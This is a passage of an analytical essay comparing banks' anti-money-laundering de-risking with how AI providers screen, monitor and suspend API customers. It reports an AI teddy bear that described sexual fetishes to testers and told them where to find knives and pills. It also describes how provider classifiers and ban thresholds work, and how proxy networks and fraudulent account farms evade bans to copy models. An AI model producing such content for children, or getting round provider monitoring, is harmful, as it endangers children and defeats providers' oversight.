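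The study mainly measures what happened to exporters. A Croatian furniture maker might sell to a shop in Munich using a letter of credit, in which the shop's bank promises to pay once the goods have shipped. If the furniture maker's bank loses its German correspondent bank, it may be unable to handle the letter or receive the payment, and the shop may buy its furniture elsewhere.

Borchert and colleagues asked 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when they had lost correspondents, and mapped the banks' branches. They then took exporters in towns where at least one branch's bank had lost a correspondent, and compared them with similar exporters in the same country and industry in towns where this hadn't happened yet. The comparison covers 23,751 firms between 2011 and 2020.

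Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years their export sales were 53 percent lower than those of the comparison firms. They partly offset this by selling more at home, but their total sales still fell, and after four years they employed 11.8 percent fewer people.

These effects are surprisingly large, given that a town counted as affected if just one of its branches belonged to a bank that had lost one correspondent, and many such banks presumably had others. But in a typical affected town, about 60 percent of the branches had lost a correspondent, which makes a substantial effect easier to believe. The result also held when Borchert and colleagues matched firms to their own main bank instead of to every bank in town. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure,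 but the four-year figures are less certain because they depend on fewer firms. In the version forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms closed.

The study does not settle the dispute over causes, because it measures what followed when a correspondent left, whatever the reason. If a German bank had pulled out of Croatia to save capital, the furniture maker would have lost the same sale. The evidence linking the withdrawals to AML enforcement is the survey of local banks and the timing of the BNP Paribas fine. In a second comparison, of trade in 17 countries before and after June 2014, exports and imports grew more slowly where more correspondents withdrew. Borchert and colleagues consider this comparison less reliable than the one between firms.

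### Stricter enforcement in America and Colombia

Ağca and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. American regulators and prosecutors became much tougher in late 2012. HSBC reached its settlement, and First Bank of Delaware, a small regional bank, lost its charter over AML failures. Ağca and colleagues reasoned that tougher enforcement would matter most in the counties that the White House had designated as centres of drug trafficking, where more deposits look suspicious, so they compared those counties with the rest of the country from 2010 to 2016.

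Small banks reduced their branches in the drug-trafficking counties by a few percent relative to other counties, while large banks expanded there. The likely reason is the fixed cost of compliance. Ağca and colleagues cite an industry estimate that anti-money-laundering work cost small banks 0.83 percent of their assets a year and large banks 0.08 percent.

The total number of branches and the total amount of lending to small businesses didn't change noticeably, and the number of businesses rose by about 1 percent relative to other counties. Stricter enforcement changed who provided banking without making it scarcer, at least by these measures. The Americans had large banks nearby that wanted their business, but the Croatian furniture maker was less likely to find a replacement because only a few big banks offer correspondent services.

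Counties with heavy drug trafficking were richer than the others in the comparison and typically had about six times as many people, so they might have attracted large banks after 2012 anyway. When Ağca and colleagues compared them only with similar counties in the same state, the growth in large banks' deposits remained, but the growth in their branches was no longer statistically clear. The data also cover branches and loans but not closed accounts. If a remittance shop in Laredo lost its account but the local bank branch stayed open, the data would not show the loss.

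Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026), in *Drug money and bank lending*, studied a Colombian rule meant to keep traffickers' money out of banks. They date the rule to 2008, well before the big American fines. Deposits fell in the municipalities with the most drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then had less to lend, and they cut credit in other municipalities relative to banks that hadn't relied on them. In a conference version of the paper, Slutzky and colleagues also found that small firms borrowing from the affected banks sold and invested less.

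The rule hurt these small firms because their bank had been lending them money that came partly from drug regions. The firms hadn't lost their accounts, and nothing suggests they had done anything wrong. The study shows that AML rules can hurt small clients without any bank deciding that a client is too risky. It can't show whether the deposits disappeared because banks turned people away or because traffickers stopped coming.

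### Remittance prices, longer routes and cash

The cost of sending money home fell worldwide after banks began closing remittance firms' accounts, though many people had feared that migrants would have to pay more. Nance and colleagues report that the average cost of sending $200 fell from about 9.5 percent in 2009 to 7.2 percent at the end of 2017, or from $19 to $14.40. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the cost rose from 5.9 percent in 2018 to 6.2 percent in 2019, or by 60 cents on $200.

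Nance and colleagues concede that falling prices don't prove the withdrawals were harmless, because prices might have fallen faster without them. Rice and von Peter found some support for this possibility. The cost of remittances generally fell by less in countries that lost more correspondents, and it was higher between countries whose banks had no direct link. They also note that every country where the cost rose had lost correspondents, but this is weak evidence because almost every country had lost some.

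Prices also depend on factors unrelated to correspondent banks. In some countries the post office has an exclusive contract with one money transfer operator, which keeps competitors out. Mobile phone transfers have made sending money cheaper. Nobody has separated these influences well enough to say how much of a $14.40 fee comes from de-risking.

Longer payment routes probably cost local banks more than they cost migrants. In the survey by Borchert and colleagues, banks that still had correspondent services reported that the cost had risen by 35 percent on average between 2017 and 2019. The share of these banks' correspondents based in the United States and Germany fell from 73 percent in 2013 to 60 percent in 2019. Banks elsewhere filled only part of the gap, often by adding another step between the payer and the recipient. Rice and von Peter point out that indirect routes can be efficient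 if they run through a country whose banks specialize in international payments.

Charities also had trouble with banks, though it is hard to tell how much of it came from AML rules. Nance and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported difficulties with banks. Only 15 percent had them regularly, and delayed transfers were the most common complaint. Respondents named Europe as the destination of delayed transfers about twice as often as the Middle East and North Africa. Nance and colleagues think this is evidence against the idea that fear of terrorist financing caused the delays. But these are counts of complaints, and American charities may send more transfers to Europe. The same survey found that small charities had more problems than large ones and that peacebuilding groups were the most likely to have accounts closed. Both findings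 fit the standard explanation better.

The most serious fear was that honest people would turn to cash couriers and unregulated dealers, whom the authorities can't easily watch. Some money transfer operators did turn to them, but there is no good estimate of how much money they moved this way. Rice and von Peter observe that most countries received more remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite losing correspondent banks, and suggest that some of the money may have come through informal channels. It may equally have come through the banks that remained.

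They also report that foreigners hold nearly 80 percent of all $100 bills, and that more of these bills go to countries with a reputation for corruption. But people in unstable countries have long wanted dollars, and the figures don't show that anyone turned to cash after their accounts were closed. In America, the evidence points the other way, if anything. Ağca and colleagues found that restaurants, convenience stores and other businesses that handle a lot of cash shrank slightly in drug-trafficking counties after 2012. If launderers had moved their money from banks into such businesses, the businesses should have grown.

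### Whether crime fell

Very little research directly addresses whether dropping risky clients reduced crime.

Ağca and colleagues looked at FBI figures for eight kinds of crime, including murder, robbery and car theft. Stricter AML enforcement had no noticeable effect on the overall crime rate in drug-trafficking counties. Burglaries fell by about 4 percent relative to other counties, but with eight categories tested, one weak result like this could easily be chance. The eight categories don't include money laundering or drug dealing, so traffickers who could no longer deposit their cash might have earned less without any change in these figures.

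Banks' own reports of suspicious activity are not much more helpful. The share that came from drug-trafficking counties rose from 74 percent in 2012 to about 80 percent in the following years. As Ağca and colleagues explain, the large banks that expanded there may have become better at spotting laundering, may have filed more reports to protect themselves, or may have taken on more criminals as clients. The rise could therefore mean that enforcement succeeded or that it failed, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

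The fall in deposits in Colombia's drug-trafficking municipalities is the best sign that an anti-money-laundering rule kept dirty money out of banks. But traffickers can keep their money in cash, cattle or land instead, so the rule may have made laundering more expensive without reducing the drug trade. In the United States, cash-heavy businesses may have contracted because there were fewer fronts for laundering, or only because legitimate businesses such as restaurants had more trouble with their banks.

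Even a clear fall in crime would not prove that excluding clients had worked. HSBC dropped clients and tightened its controls at about the same time, so if less drug money passed through it afterwards, the tighter controls alone may explain the drop. To learn whether exclusion helped, researchers would need to compare banks that dropped risky clients with banks that kept similar clients and watched them more closely. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison.

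### How much of the decline AML rules explain

AML and sanctions enforcement very probably caused some banks to drop some clients. The evidence is strongest for client banks in countries that the FATF repeatedly listed, and for firms sending money to places like Somalia, where Barclays cited fear of punishment. It is also good for local remittance firms whose banks closed their accounts because a foreign correspondent bank ordered them to. Nance and colleagues convincingly dispute the claim that AML rules were the main cause everywhere, but not the claim that they contributed.

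Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of that contribution. Rice and von Peter cite the closest thing to one, a 2017 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. About 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third said the relationships were no longer profitable, because of the cost of due diligence or for other economic reasons. About 22 percent cited compliance or reputation. These are shares of banks rather than of closed accounts, and a bank could give more than one reason. They suggest that fear of punishment alone explains a minority of the exits, and that how much AML rules as a whole contributed depends heavily on how many accounts became unprofitable because of the checks.

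Few clients in northern Europe looked dangerous. Banks may have ended some links there because the checks had become too expensive even for safe clients, and others because they wanted to save capital or had more correspondents than they needed. Payment data can't show which of these reasons applied.

Researchers could settle much of this with the banks' files. For each closed account, the files would show what the client paid, what its review cost, what examiners had said about it and whether anyone had found a suspicious payment. Researchers could then check whether banks dropped harmless clients that had been profitable until the checks became stricter. Banks have little reason to publish these files, which might reveal that they blamed regulators when they closed the account of a client they had wanted to drop for years.

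## How AI providers screen, limit and suspend API customers now

AI providers let almost anyone open an account. They make most of their decisions about a customer after the first payment, based on what they can see from then on. The makers of the talking rabbit could sign up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and send their first request the same afternoon. The provider would not study their ownership records or ask what they planned to sell, whereas the New York bank did both with the bank on the island.

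### Signing up

To open an account, a new developer mostly needs an email address, a phone number and a payment card. None of the three companies sells everywhere, and Anthropic lists opening an account from an unsupported location as a ground for a ban.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an identity check for developers who want certain advanced models, saying that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its policies. Somebody at the firm submits a government identity document, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name. But OpenAI would learn nothing about the rabbit from the check, because the danger there comes from the system prompt and the age of the users, which an identity document doesn't show.

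The check costs OpenAI little and takes an honest developer a few minutes. Developers whose documents OpenAI doesn't accept can't use the models that require the check, but they can still use the others.

In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing service to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. Under this rule, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company loses access even if it has never misused Claude.

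### Spending limits

Providers also cap what a new customer can spend. In 2025 a developer using OpenAI's API who had paid $5 could spend up to $100 a month. One who had paid $1,000 in total, and had made the first payment at least 30 days earlier, could spend $200,000 a month. Anthropic and Google used similar tiers. The rabbit's makers, at $250 a month, would have needed OpenAI's second tier, which required $50 in payments and a week's wait.

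These caps protect the provider from stolen cards and ration computing power. They don't depend on the product, so they rise at the same rate for the rabbit firm and the firm that writes property listings. A provider worried about damages claims over toys would get little help from them after the first week or two.

Anthropic can't spend much more than this on checking most of its customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile based partly on the share prospectus, reports that about 11,900 customers paid at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, together providing 74 percent of revenue. The remaining 26 percent, roughly $9.2 billion, came from some 40 million smaller customers, or about $230 each. The 40 million presumably include many people who subscribe to Claude for their own use, so the typical small API customer may pay more. Still, the $200 automated check in the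 earlier example would use up the whole margin on a $230 customer, so real checks must cost far less.

By the same figures, small customers together account for $9.2 billion, so Anthropic has a strong reason not to drop them as a class, even though losing any one of them would hardly matter.

### What the policies rule out

Every API customer also accepts a usage policy. Most of its bans, such as those on malware and on sexual content involving children, place no burden on an honest firm, but the rules on sensitive advice are more demanding.

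Anthropic's policy lists law, healthcare, insurance and finance among its high-risk uses. If a product gives consumers advice in these fields, a qualified professional must review the advice before it reaches them, and the API customer must disclose that it came from AI. Since September 2025, these requirements have applied only to consumer products, not to tools that one business sells to another. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Google's terms for the Gemini API have ruled out use in clinical practice.

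For a small firm, a condition of this kind can amount to a refusal. Suppose two people build an app that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices, and a lawyer at $120 an hour needs five minutes to check each answer. Each answer then costs $10, which few tenants facing eviction will pay. A large law firm that sells the same service already employs the lawyers. The condition can create this difference without the provider examining either company.

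The firm could also ignore the rule, and Anthropic probably couldn't tell from the traffic alone that no lawyer was reading the answers. Such a clause may therefore do less to prevent an accident than to help the provider afterward, when it can point to the rule the customer broke.

### From reviewing apps to watching traffic

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to developers from a waiting list. Developers used to need OpenAI's approval before releasing an application to the public. They had to describe the application, and OpenAI could ask for changes, such as a filter or a limit on how much text users could generate.

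Jason Rohrer, a game designer, ran Project December, a service that let people build their own chatbots. One customer used it to simulate his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to add a content filter, monitor the conversations and stop customers from designing their own bots. He refused, OpenAI ended his access, and he continued the service with weaker models. OpenAI made these demands although no court had ruled that it would be liable for a chatbot's effect on a grieving man, and no proposed law would have made it liable.

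OpenAI ended its waiting list in November 2021 but kept reviewing applications for about another year. It stopped requiring developers to register their applications in November 2022, and said in March 2023 that better automated monitoring had allowed it to end the review. The growing number of developers probably mattered too. In March 2021 OpenAI counted a little over 300 applications, which a small team could review by hand. In 2025 it counted 4 million developers, and spending an hour reviewing one product from each would occupy about 2,000 people for a year.

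OpenAI relaxed its checks on small customers as its business grew, whereas banks in the 2010s were tightening theirs. OpenAI could do this partly because no regulator required manual reviews, so it could stop paying for them once software seemed good enough.

Providers now rely mainly on monitoring to police API customers. Classifiers score requests and replies, and repeated bad scores lead to a warning or a harsher penalty. Anthropic warns an API customer when violations across its whole account reach certain thresholds. The effect on small firms depends on how Anthropic sets these thresholds, which its help page doesn't explain. A threshold based on the number of violating requests would catch firms with millions of users first, while one based on their share of all requests would leave small firms more exposed. For example, if a small firm's toy rabbit handles 2,000 requests a week, one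 teenager who sends it 20 obscene prompts in an evening would account for 1 percent of that week's traffic. The same prompts would be a negligible share of a large toy company's traffic.

According to Google's documentation on abuse monitoring, the company may first write to the developer, then limit usage for a time, then suspend access temporarily. It closes accounts only in serious cases or as a last resort. This graduated response suits small customers well, because many of their violations will come from a careless prompt or one bad user, and a firm can fix either in a day if somebody tells it about the problem.

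### Models for approved customers only

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and, according to Sacra, is available only to customers in trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. A security firm that tests banks' defences may need a model that will write working attack code, and Anthropic wants to know who that firm is before providing one.

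These restrictions don't affect most small developers. The estate agents' firm, for example, has no use for attack code. The burden falls on small companies in these two fields, such as a three-person firm that looks for security holes, because vetting each one has a fixed cost.

When Anthropic published a report on misuse in September 2026, it said its latest general models also had stronger safeguards against biological research that could help make weapons, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. The safeguards will presumably block some requests from honest biologists too, but those biologists keep their accounts and can use Claude for everything else.

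### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it closes. The first two rows below come from Anthropic (2025) and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the third from its later update, and the last from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
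| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Even allowing for some appeals carried over from 2025, the reversals mean that Anthropic itself judged at least tens of thousands of its bans in the first half of 2026 to be wrong.

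The 11 percent can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and no one will appeal the bans on a thousand accounts that a script opened with stolen cards. There could also be more mistaken bans than the 42,000 that were reversed, since some people with a good case will have given up or moved to a competitor.

A worse problem is that the figures don't show how bans affect small developers' access. They combine API customers with people who use the Claude app, and they don't give the reason for each ban. The table would look the same if 50,000 of the banned accounts had belonged to harmless small API customers whom Anthropic dropped to avoid lawsuits.

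The appeal itself is a form. A banned customer logs in, fills it out and waits for Anthropic's Safeguards team, which handles violations. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation for unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can ask for a review with a button on the login screen. Anthropic's help page warned that answers were taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. A week without an answer annoys a hobbyist, but it could finish a firm whose only product talks through the API. (Whether the law should give customers a right to notice and a timely appeal is a separate matter.)

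### What Anthropic told investors

In its share prospectus, called an S-1, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue, earned before Anthropic limited or ended these customers' access.

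Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026. It expects the share to fall and warned investors that its growth could suffer. It also admitted that some customers get around the safeguards or come back with new accounts. Its reason for giving up this much revenue need not be liability. EconoTimes doesn't report who the customers were or which rules they broke, so they could include a company reselling access in a forbidden country as well as one with a dangerous toy.

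In the prospectus, Anthropic is more pessimistic about liability itself. It warns that an agent with deep access to a customer's systems might delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, Free Press Journal reports. It is unsure whether an agent's action legally binds whoever deployed it. It also discloses that people have used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, despite the safeguards. The harm from a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

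Companies use such warnings to tell investors that liability could be expensive. But in press accounts of the filing, Anthropic doesn't say it has dropped or plans to drop customers who are too poor to share a damages award. A company has good legal reasons to disclose a policy like that if it would reduce revenue, as Anthropic did with enforcement. But dropping a few thousand toy makers that each pay $3,000 a year would cost Anthropic several million dollars, far too little to interest investors, so its silence is only weak evidence that it has no such policy.

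Large customers are in a different position. Before the public filing, 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, reported that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, about $550 million apiece. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10 percent of revenue, but the five largest together still supplied about a quarter. Many large customers have no long-term contract and "can walk at any time", according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

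If one of those five broke a rule, Anthropic would have to weigh the violation against more than a billion dollars a year. Tuch's worry about gatekeepers who depend on the clients they monitor applies directly. Large customers can also negotiate their terms, while the rabbit's makers simply clicked "accept". Nolan reports that Anthropic warned that some buyers may demand extra contractual protection because of its dispute with the Pentagon, which has designated the company a supply-chain risk.

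### The talking bear

OpenAI has cut off one real company that closely resembles the rabbit's makers. FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker, sold a $99 teddy bear named Kumma that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, talked to the bear for up to an hour at a time. They reported on 13 November 2025 that it had explained sexual fetishes in detail, asked which would be the most fun to explore, and told them where to find knives, pills and matches.

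According to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*, OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and promised a safety audit. OpenAI told reporters that its rules against sexualising or endangering minors applied to every API developer and that it monitored and enforced them, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. But OpenAI acted only after a consumer group had bought the bear and published the results. Either the classifiers missed these conversations or nobody followed up on what they flagged.

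FoloToy resumed sales on 24 November after what it called a full week of review, but it is less clear which AI model its toys used afterwards. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the company's web portal then offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model. Gizmodo found a statement on FoloToy's site that its toys ran on GPT-4o. When the news agency AFP checked on 27 November, the site listed the bear's chatbot as one from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025).

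The bear went back on sale, running on a ByteDance service according to FoloToy. Despite Landymore's headline, it is unconfirmed whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered his question about it, and the menu on FoloToy's website may be out of date or list a model that no longer works. OpenAI also never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so if it did restore access, outsiders can't tell whether it changed its mind or a fixed penalty ended.

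Losing access to OpenAI's models delayed FoloToy only slightly. Its customers could already choose between models from several companies. Some of the bad answers PIRG got in its tests, including the advice on knives and matches, came from a model made by the French company Mistral, so removing OpenAI's models would not have fixed them.

When PIRG retested the bear in December, it no longer taught children to light matches or talked about kinks, according to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension may have forced FoloToy to act, or the newspaper coverage may have been enough, since the company promised its audit in the same few days. The change in the toy matters more for children than the loss of one supplier, and a provider might have achieved as much by keeping FoloToy on condition that it passed a test.

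OpenAI's technology remained in other AI toys, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), and its partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, continued. Calling this favouritism would be unfair on this evidence, because no one had found a Mattel toy saying what Kumma said.

### Employees locked out

In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a financial technology company based in Argentina. The suspension email mentioned a violation of the usage policy but didn't specify it. Belo's staff lost their conversation histories and the connections they had built between Claude and other software. The chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly that his only way to appeal was an online form.

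Anthropic restored a fintech firm's suspended accounts after about 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false positive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). The OECD incident record *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* also attributes the suspension to automated safeguards, but the record is AI-written and adds no evidence of its own. A company whose chief executive had a smaller audience might have waited longer.

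Belo's employees used these accounts for their own work, and the reports don't mention any product for Belo's customers that stopped working. The case shows that automated enforcement can shut out a whole company by mistake, and that the company may not learn why, but it isn't an example of a provider rejecting an API customer's product.

An anonymous employee of an agricultural technology firm, posting as alpinisme on a forum for programmers, described a similar case in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. According to the post, around 70 people at the firm found their accounts suspended on a Monday, and nobody had answered their appeal a day and a half later. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertiliser, which can be used in bombs, had triggered an alert. The story is unconfirmed, and Anthropic may have had a good reason unknown to the employee.

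According to the post, the firm also had an API account, and its keys kept working. Anthropic sent a renewal bill, although the administrators could no longer log in to see what they were paying for. If Anthropic had judged the firm too great a liability, it would have been odd to lock out the staff but leave the API running. It is more likely that separate systems that didn't share information handled the two accounts.

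### Signs of liability as the motive

If a provider withdraws access because it fears having to pay for customers' conduct, the withdrawal would probably follow a new law, ruling or credible lawsuit that made such payments more likely. It would probably affect whole classes of customer, such as toymakers or firms without insurance, including some customers that had broken no rule, because the provider would be dropping them for what they might cost it.

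None of these signs is enough alone. A faulty fraud filter also affects innocent customers, as happened to Belo. All three signs together would be hard to explain any other way, but no documented case has all three.

FoloToy has none of them. OpenAI acted against a single customer that had broken its rules, after bad publicity rather than a change in the law. It may still have thought about lawsuits, as several families were suing it over ChatGPT at the time, but it would have had enough reason to dissociate itself from FoloToy's bear even without any legal exposure.

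Other restrictions have clearer causes, such as the need to protect models from copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Controls against such copying flag large volumes of systematic questions, so they are more likely to affect a heavy user than a toy firm. The risk of copying also partly explains providers' interest in identity checks and ownership.

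Computing power is scarce too. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026. A provider that runs short may favour its most profitable customers, and small developers could lose capacity in a way that looks like de-risking. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said computing power was limited. Windsurf lost access because of who might own it, and no one has reported that it broke any rule.

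Governments restrict access directly. In June 2026 an American export-control order forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 off general sale, and every developer who had built on the model lost access, regardless of size or record. The model returned on 1 July after 19 days, according to *Fable 5 Is Back. The Gate Stayed* (2026), a post by the AI vendor Anuma. The post adds that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same period as a limited preview with government vetting. For those 19 days, the Fable 5 order interrupted small customers' access more than any known case of a provider avoiding liability.

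| Restriction | Followed a rise in liability? | Fell on a whole class? | Hit customers who broke no rule? | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and FoloToy, 2025 | No | No | No | Rule-breaking, made public |
| Anthropic and Belo, 2026 | No | No | Yes | Error in automated enforcement |
| Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Competition, scarce computing power |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | National security, copying |
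| Export-control order on Fable 5, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Government order |
| Google's ban on products for under-18s | No clear link | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Google's ban looks most like a response to liability for injuries to children, because it excludes careful developers along with reckless ones. But Google's terms already contained a similar ban by the end of 2024, before the May 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Children's privacy law gives Google another reason for the ban, since collecting a young child's data without a parent's consent is illegal in the United States even if nobody is hurt. Google may have had both reasons in mind.

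In late 2025, after that ruling and lawsuits from several families, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The restriction applied to all minors, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The company also cited questions from regulators, so liability was only part of the reason. The decision suggests that an AI company will give up a whole class of customers under enough legal pressure, but Character.AI was restricting its own app's users, and a provider dropping API customers would be a further step.

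The absence of a clear case is only weak evidence so far. A provider can decline to build a children's programme, or quietly add a line to its list of banned uses, without suspending a customer who might complain online. More importantly, providers have had little liability to react to, since the American bills haven't passed and the EU's new rules are only now starting to apply. Banks could learn from HSBC's settlement, but no AI provider has yet lost a case over a small customer's product.

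## How far the banking record applies to AI

There are so few AI cases that predictions about liability have to be based on evidence from other industries, usually banking. But banks differ from AI providers on every term of the formula for deciding whom to serve.

| Term | Correspondent bank | AI provider | Small customers' access, compared with banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking cost, *F* | The law requires a review of every client bank, mostly by people | No general duty to review each customer, and software does most of the work | Better |
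| Chance of a costly harm, *q* | Depends on payments whose purpose the bank can't see | Depends partly on text the provider can usually scan, and on its own model | Better where the text reveals the danger |
| Margin, *mR* | A few dollars a payment, and small countries stay small | Possibly a large part of the bill, and some start-ups grow | Better, unless computing power runs short |
| Size of the loss, *L* | Fines, prosecution or a lost licence for poor controls | Damages for injuries, with no fixed ceiling | Better under negligence, possibly worse under strict liability |
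| Share recovered, *r* | Almost nothing from any client | Most of the loss from a rich customer, almost nothing from a poor one | Worse |

### Checks, penalties and repayment

The law required the New York bank to review the island's bank, however harmless it looked. No comparable law makes OpenAI study the firm that writes property listings, and in the earlier figures the provider lost money on that firm only when a person had to check it. Harmless small developers are therefore much less likely to lose access than harmless small banks were, as long as courts and regulators accept automated checks. A legislature that copied the bank rules would remove most of this advantage.

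The penalties are harder to compare. An AI provider has no banking licence to lose, and damages, unlike HSBC's settlement, bear some relation to the injury. But a bank with good controls faced little risk of punishment for a client's crime, whereas strict liability would make even a careful provider pay. The proposals to prosecute developers of hacking agents would make the penalties for AI more like those in banking, because a company can't insure its executives against prison.

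Recovery is the one term on which small developers are plainly worse off than small banks. A bank normally can't pass its fine on to the client, so it loses the same amount whether the client is rich or poor. A provider can recover civil damages from a customer that has money, which is why the toy maker's expected liability in the earlier table was ten times the large customer's. Unlike bank penalties, civil liability therefore gives a provider a reason to prefer wealthy customers.

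### What a provider can read

The best argument against the banking analogy is that an AI provider can see what its customers are doing, because it receives the whole conversation. A bank can't tell whether a payment was for paint or cocaine.

Automated scanning of a small developer's traffic is cheap. Suppose the developer's chatbot has 2,000 exchanges a week, or 104,000 a year, each 500 tokens long, and a classifier costs 10 cents per million tokens. The provider could scan every exchange for about $5 a year. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need nearly 870 hours. The cost of scanning also rises and falls with use, so it doesn't burden small customers the way a $40,000 annual review burdens a small bank.

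The provider can also change the model, whereas a bank can't change money to prevent its use in drug deals. If the provider trains the model to tell children to ask an adult before eating anything they find, every toy that uses the model becomes safer at once, and the provider doesn't have to drop any customers.

This argument rules out a simple prediction that AI providers will do what banks did, but it has three weak points. The first is that providers cannot see some traffic. Small firms rarely get zero-retention terms themselves, but they may buy access through a bigger company that has negotiated them.

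The second is that the danger may lie outside the text, as when heart tablets are kept in the bathroom and a child calls them sweets. Other harms appear only when somebody looks at many accounts together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any honest firm might send. It became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Rivals were using the answers to train their own models. Money launderers similarly split a large deposit into small ones.

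The third is false alarms. Suppose 10 of the rabbit's 104,000 exchanges in a year are dangerous, and the classifier catches nine of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless exchanges. It produces 113 alerts, and 104 of them are wrong. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each alert, the time HSBC's staff had, the reviews take almost six hours and cost about $226 at $40 an hour. Together with the $5 scan, they use up about 15% of the $1,500 margin on the account. A provider can avoid the cost of review by letting software suspend accounts on its own, but it will then sometimes lock out an innocent company, as Anthropic did with Belo.

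### Resellers and routers

An island bank that lost its New York account could still send payments to Miami through a bank in Panama. Developers can also reach AI models through intermediaries. Cloud marketplaces sell access to several companies' models, and a routing service gives a developer one account and forwards each request to the model the developer chooses.

Small developers would have good reason to buy through such companies if providers became more selective about customers. Suppose 1,000 property-listing firms, each spending $3,000 a year, buy through one reseller. The provider then has a single customer spending $3 million a year. It pays $50,000 to check the reseller and expects $50,000 of liability across all the firms, of which the reseller repays 90 percent. That leaves the provider with $1,445,000. If it had to check each firm by hand, it would lose $550,000.

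Someone still has to decide whether to check the 1,000 firms. A reseller that keeps 5 percent of the bill earns $150 a year from each, so it can't afford a $2,000 manual check either. It could spread the cost of a cheaper check over many providers, since a developer who has shown identity documents once needn't show them again for every model. But 1,000 toy makers would cause one $5 million accident a year on average, and the reseller would owe the provider $4.5 million of that out of $150,000 in earnings. Amazon could pay that, but a start-up routing service couldn't, and the provider would again be dealing with a customer too poor to share the loss.

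It is also unclear who would monitor how the models are used. Partnership on AI points out that a hosting service that runs models for its users can monitor use much as an application developer can. When a model runs on a cloud company's computers, the cloud company may be better placed to do this than the model's maker. But each may assume that the other is monitoring, and Partnership on AI warns that when responsibility is spread along a chain of companies like this, it can end up with no one. Large banks were similarly unsure whether they had to check their clients' customers, and the World Bank found that this uncertainty made them more cautious.

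An illicit version of this trade already exists. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network of account farms, identity brokers and dealers in unused quotas. Proxy servers connect them and relay developers' requests through accounts that only look legitimate. Sellers advertise these "relay stations" on Taobao and Telegram, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used to copy its models with requests from unrelated customers. An honest developer who bought access from that network would lose service whenever Anthropic banned the account they shared.

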